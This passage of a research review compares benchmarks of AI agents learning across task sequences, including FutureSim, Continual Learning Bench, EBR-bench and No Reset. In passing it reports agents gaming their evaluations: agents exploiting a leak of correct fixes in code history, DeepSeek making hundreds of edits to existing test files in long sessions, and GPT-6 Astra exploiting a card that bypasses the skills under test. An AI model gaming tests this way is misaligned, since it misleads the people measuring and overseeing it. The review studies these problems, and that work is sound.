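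Asawa and colleagues reply that the tasks in a series must also have something in common that an agent can learn. They set three conditions. The agent must start well below the maximum score, with room for gains that general ability alone can't produce. The tasks must share some hidden structure, such as the odd naming conventions of a particular database. And earlier tasks must give feedback that helps with later ones. In their view, these conditions rule out chaining tasks from existing benchmarks, because benchmark designers usually make tasks varied and independent. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL also uses purpose-built task streams.

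The reply is right that unrelated tasks give an agent little to learn, but it goes too far in ruling out existing tasks. Forty bug reports from the same repository share a codebase, and twenty errands for the same phone user share a contact list. Streams of ordinary tasks can also show whether keeping the history helps or harms an agent on work it could have done without it, which purpose-built streams can't. DeepSeek's six-point drop on SWE-Bench Pro would not have appeared in a benchmark with resets, and the benefits of memory might have hidden it in a stream designed to reward memory.

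Learning across tasks therefore depends on both the tasks and the procedure. A comparison table could have one column for what the tasks have in common and another for what the agent may keep between tasks. For Gaia2's search tasks, the first entry would be the same however researchers ran them, but the second would change from "nothing" to "conversation, files and phone data" when they removed the resets.

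Naming what the tasks have in common would also help readers judge whether that common element is worth learning. In a pilot run for *No Reset*, a setup error left the correct fixes visible in the code's history. The agents found them in the early tasks, and by the third task they were solving everything. With resets, no agent exploited the error. The agents' gain was excellent by the formula, even though it came from learning where to find the answers.

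## Experiments that measure learning across tasks

Scores in FutureSim may rise because fresh news arrives every day, so the rise can't show that agents learn from their mistakes. Other experiments keep the available information the same and change only what the agent carries over from earlier tasks. Their results range from clear gains to clear losses, depending on the tasks, the model and the kind of memory.

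### How FutureSim works

A language model wrote FutureSim's questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles. Filters removed questions with leaked answers, wrong dates or poor wording, leaving 330. One question is who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. All the questions are open when the simulation begins on December 24, 2025, and they resolve between January 1 and March 28, 2026, after the tested models' training data ends.

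The agent can search an archive of 7.36 million news articles, but only those dated up to the current simulated day, and it has no web access. To show why this precaution is needed, Goel and colleagues report that a commercial search engine, set to exclude anything after January 30, returned a page naming the medallists in an Olympic ski race held in February.

The agent decides when to submit a forecast and when to move to the next day. Once a question resolves, the agent can see the right answer and the score of its forecast. It can then use this feedback on the remaining questions, for example by becoming less confident.

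A forecast can name up to five outcomes, with probabilities that add up to at most 1. Let p(o) be the probability given to outcome o, and let x(o) be 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The Brier skill score is

score = 1 − the sum of (p(o) − x(o))² over all outcomes,

and the sum includes the right answer even if the agent didn't name it. Suppose an agent forecasts the winner of the February 2026 Super Bowl and gives the Seattle Seahawks 55%, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10%. The Seahawks won, so it scores

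1 − (0.55 − 1)² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725.

This rule penalizes overconfidence. If an agent names one outcome with probability p, and the true chance is q, its expected score is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. If p is more than twice q, the expected score is negative, and the agent would do better not to forecast. For example, an agent that gives 60% to guesses that come true a quarter of the time loses 0.06 per question on average.

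### News, memory and feedback in FutureSim

GPT-5.5 was the best forecaster, and its top answer was right on about 25% of the questions. The open-weight models scored below zero in their usual harnesses. Even GPT-5.5 was often overconfident, giving a wrong answer a probability of at least 50% in 27.4% of its wrong final forecasts.

To see where GPT-5.5's accuracy came from, Goel and colleagues changed the conditions while keeping the model in Codex at very high reasoning effort:

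| Condition | New articles | Results of earlier questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal simulation | Yes | Yes | 24.8% |
| No articles after the first day | No | Presumably yes | 17.9% |
| Each question asked afresh, a day before it resolved | Yes | No | 31.2% |

The difference between 24.8% and 17.9%, about 23 questions, shows how much fresh news helped. The run without new articles is also the closest FutureSim comes to testing feedback alone, assuming the agent still saw how earlier questions had turned out. Even with that feedback, the agent kept revising its forecasts without new evidence, became more confident, and ended with a negative Brier skill score.

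GPT-5.5 got about 21 more questions right when it answered each one afresh than when it updated its forecasts through the simulation. When answering afresh, it had no earlier forecast to stick to and could focus fully on each question, and the comparison can't separate these two advantages. It also had no feedback from other questions, so any benefit from feedback in the normal simulation was too small to close the gap in accuracy. But answering afresh didn't significantly improve the Brier skill score. The fresh forecasts gave the correct answer the highest probability more often, but distributed their probabilities poorly.

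In another test, all agents started from the forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less and Qwen barely improved. None reached zero, the score for making no forecast, even though they could see that their forecasts were losing points. Goel and colleagues conclude that leading agents fail to move away from bad starting forecasts.

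That conclusion needs qualifying because the harness may have caused part of the failure. All agents in this test used Goel and colleagues' own harness, and its published prompt tells them to change a forecast or redo it from scratch only if they find specific new evidence. An agent that followed these instructions couldn't respond to bad scores by lowering its confidence on every remaining question, which would have been the simplest remedy. Repeating the test without these instructions would show how much of the failure comes from the models.

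The same harness clears the agent's context after every simulated day, so its notes are the main link to earlier work. Goel and colleagues tested three models without memory, and all three did worse. This comparison holds the news constant, which makes it better evidence of learning than a rising score. But the notes held evidence and reasons for earlier forecasts as well as lessons from resolved questions, and the test removed all of these at once. Some notes also did harm, because models later treated their own earlier reasoning as established fact.

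None of these tests isolates learning from feedback. Researchers could isolate it by keeping the news and the notes but hiding the results and scores of resolved questions. Any drop in performance would then show how much the feedback had helped.

### Hidden patterns in Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues' Continual Learning Bench contains 301 problems in six series. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It may make up to 15 queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through the series, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned is no longer correct.

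The other series consist of radio scans, clinical studies, software issues, sales forecasts and poker hands against an opponent with a fixed, exploitable strategy. In the radio series, transmitters stop broadcasting for long periods, so an agent that remembers earlier scans can report channels that don't appear in the current scan.

The systems differ in how they retain information. Some keep the full history in the context window, and some give the model a notepad. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code and Codex compact the history as it grows. The table, from Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard, gives each system's normalised gain over its own results with resets.

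| Model | Full history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Coding harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1% | 18.2% | – | – | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 15.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.5% | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6% | 8.1% | – | – | – |

In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only these 12 systems, so it doesn't cover models released since the spring. All 12 improved with experience, but none achieved more than a quarter of the possible improvement.

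Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Full history did beat the notepad with Sonnet 4.6, and it beat ACE, which was also the most expensive system at about $63 per run. But Mem0 gained more than full history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad gained more with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper's margins of error, mostly between 3 and 9 points, are wide enough to make several of these comparisons ties. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that dedicated memory systems often fail to help.

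The averages also combine series with very different results. When Sonnet 4.6 kept its full history, it clearly learned from the sales and radio series. In the database series, it gained partly because the version with resets often scored zero. It gained very little from the poker, software and clinical series. In the clinical series, no system found the pattern that experts had judged learnable, and the agents seemed to follow misleading correlations instead.

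The plasticity and stability results suggest that different kinds of memory help at different times. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability, meaning that it benefited most from older experience when conditions changed. Full history and Claude Code did better on plasticity, which is learning from feedback within a stretch of similar problems. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, but this does not necessarily mean that it forgot anything.

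### Practising a board game

Learning should be easiest to detect when an agent repeats the same task. EBR-bench has an agent repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Each playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign and has 21 possible objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to finish one. The agent receives the rules, may keep notes, and is told that only its last few playthroughs count.

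Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement across 30 playthroughs and completed far fewer objectives than the 20 an expert completes. The models also experimented little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and every model tested used the same type of deck in at least half of its practice games.

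Better notes alone might not have been enough. In Earthborne Rangers, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and a random player takes 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. When Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so part of the difficulty was turning general advice into moves.

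Epoch AI then added a baseline in which each model also plays a short run of two playthroughs, with instructions to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the best score from the last two playthroughs of the long run minus the best score from the short run. Using two playthroughs from each run keeps the long run from benefiting from extra chances. The baseline can still include a little learning, because the first playthrough can help with the second.

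Epoch AI's current benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, shows that the launch headline is out of date. At the end of July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice, and other leading models had gained between two and three. The Opus 5.5 figure comes from a single experimental setting, so its usual gain may be smaller, but learning scores have clearly risen since July.

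GPT-6 Astra's high scores are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, a researcher who works on the benchmark, summarises an October update in which Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one powerful card. The best human player had used the card too. Epoch AI has since banned it because it bypasses much of the travel and fatigue management that the benchmark is meant to test. Finding such a card through practice would be a good example of learning, but a final score can't show whether Astra found it that way or spotted it in the card list before its first game.

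The point at which the harness compacts the history can affect scores as much as practice does. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the harness compacted the history at 250,000 tokens than when it did so near the limit of the model's context window, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences amount to two or three objectives, about the same as most of the learning scores reported in October, so changing this setting could change how models rank on learning.

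An outside audit by Generality Labs also found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Generality Labs suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. EBR-bench therefore estimates how much an agent learns with little help, and the same model might learn much more in a better harness.

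### Ordinary tasks without resets

Continual Learning Bench rewards agents for finding hidden patterns, and EBR-bench lets them repeat the same game. *No Reset* instead tests what happens when an agent does a series of ordinary jobs in one long session. Each coding task starts from the correct version of the code, so earlier mistakes don't spoil later tasks as they can in HandsOffBench and EvoCode-Bench. In Gaia2 the simulated phone keeps its state, including the results of any errors.

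On average over the three sets of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two points of their scores with resets, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 points. GPT-5.4 became less reliable on SWE-Bench Pro, where the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points, although its average score fell by only 0.2 points.

In long sessions, all three models wrote between 20% and 60% less text per task. On Gaia2, the reduction began with the second task, before the harness had summarised any history. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models looked at fewer files and started editing sooner. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seem to have reused what they knew about the code without losing accuracy. DeepSeek cut its effort further and made 542 edits to existing test files, compared with 56 when it had resets.

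Reusing old work can also preserve a mistake. In one Gaia2 session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped after 130. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks with the same limit. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit and 86.7% with scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. The tasks in the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the scripts may not explain the whole gap.

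Raising the context window on SWE-Bench Pro from 200,000 to 1 million tokens gave the models more room for history, but GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek lost 15.1. Information lost in summaries therefore can't be the main cause of the decline. Very frequent summaries didn't solve the problem either, because two of the models then spent extra effort recovering what the summaries had left out.

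### Training agents on task sequences

*No Reset* also tested whether training could fix the problem. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. The model was Muse Glimmer-30B, which is much smaller than the leading models, and it trained on phone errands like those in Gaia2.

In their method, Seq-RL, the model begins with a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, including earlier failures, and then attempts six more tasks without a reset. The reward for each task except the last is

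0.85 × its own result + 0.15 × the average result of the later tasks.

An agent that completes an errand with a faulty script can therefore lose some reward if the script spoils the errands that follow. To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers trained other copies of the model on the same tasks without the saved session, without the sequences, or without either. They then tested all of them on SWE-Bench Pro, although the training had included no programming:

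| Training | With resets | One long session | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Separate tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Sequences of six tasks | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Separate tasks after a saved session | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Sequences after a saved session (Seq-RL) | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Ordinary training on separate tasks did not improve performance in long sessions. Practice with a long history accounts for most of the improvement, since adding sequences raised the score by only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. However, the agent trained on sequences with Seq-RL produced 21% to 41% less output text than the one trained on separate tasks placed after a saved session.

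Agents trained with Seq-RL also kept checking their work, spending 2.7 turns per coding task on tests in long sessions, compared with about 1.1 for the original model. The training made past experience less harmful, but the model still did slightly worse with its history than without it on all three sets of tasks. Seq-RL did improve the model's progress in all four areas of MemoryArena, a separate benchmark whose sessions depend on one another, so the training may help more when the history contains something the agent needs.

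### Interference between tasks and tools

Experience from one kind of task can hurt performance on another, so the effect of memory depends on how the tasks in a stream are related. In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues object that many lifelong learning benchmarks use naive task streams and do little to analyse these relationships, so they build controlled streams instead. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, these streams cover coding, research and language reasoning, and test both memory and the ability to combine what an agent has learned on different tasks. This control matters when measuring plasticity and stability, since an agent can fail to improve simply because the tasks have nothing useful in common.

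*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* measures this interference on streams of code-repair tasks. Over 27 pairs of streams in random order, an agent that retrieved only skills from the same family of tasks scored 0.063 higher on average than one with unrestricted memory, and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. Unrestricted memory was therefore about 0.008 worse than never updating, although a difference that small could be chance.

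Part of the problem is limited space in the context window. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) show that old and new experiences compete when an agent retrieves memories. An agent that stores everything loses no information, but it may still fail to find the right memory when it needs it.

Developers can cause a similar problem by improving the harness. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) adds tools, skills or helper agents step by step and tests whether the system can still do its earlier tasks. The researchers found what they call "harness-induced forgetting", though the results varied widely across environments and the three kinds of addition. But an agent that picks the wrong tool from a longer list may not have forgotten anything. Removing the new tools and testing again would show whether it had.

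### Comparing the designs

These experiments control for different things, which affects what each can show about learning:

| Experiment | Comparison without earlier experience | Order of tasks | Same model in different harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSim | Partial: no memory, or each question alone | Fixed by the calendar | Yes |
| Continual Learning Bench | Yes, for every system | Can vary between runs | Yes |
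| EBR-bench | Partial: a run of two playthroughs | Same game each time | In side experiments |
| No Reset | Yes, for every task | Fixed | No, but with different context windows |
| Task-specific memory | Yes: an agent that never updates its memory | Random | No, but with different memory rules |

*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) orders the 100 subtasks in each of its five streams partly by difficulty, so it also runs each subtask independently as a baseline. A fair baseline must also match the number of attempts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which is based on professional work, found that feedback and a second submission together raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but some of that increase may come from the second attempt alone.

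Separating the model's effect from the harness's is difficult even with good baselines. In Continual Learning Bench, GPT-5.4's gain ranged from 7.7% to 22.4% depending on its memory system. Across five models that all kept their full history, gains ranged from 3.6% to 24.1%.

FutureSim and Continual Learning Bench tested memory against different baselines, so their seemingly conflicting results can both be true. FutureSim cleared the context each day and found that agents with notes did better than agents without them. Continual Learning Bench compared notepads with the full history, and the notepads often did worse.

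Keeping the whole history worked well for Sonnet 4.6 in Continual Learning Bench, but a larger window hurt every model in *No Reset*. The sizes of the histories may explain the difference. The series in Continual Learning Bench contain between 12 and 120 problems, many of them short, while the *No Reset* sessions with the larger window kept up to 900,000 tokens of history. In EBR-bench, the best amount of history differs between models, so no single rule is likely to fit all of them.

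Agents gained from experience in Continual Learning Bench but not in *No Reset*. This is unsurprising because the tasks in Continual Learning Bench reward discovering a hidden pattern, while agents can already solve the tasks in *No Reset* from a fresh start. *No Reset* also uses success as its main score and reports effort separately, so an agent that learns to do the same job with half the work shows no gain in that score.

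The coding results are harder to reconcile. Continual Learning Bench scores agents on software issues by how few steps they need, but its top system gained almost nothing on them. In *No Reset*, agents needed far fewer turns when they worked through a series of issues from the same project. The studies used different models, harnesses and software projects, and *No Reset* had up to 40 issues per session, while Continual Learning Bench had 19. Running the same model and harness on both sets of issues would show whether the difference comes from the tasks.
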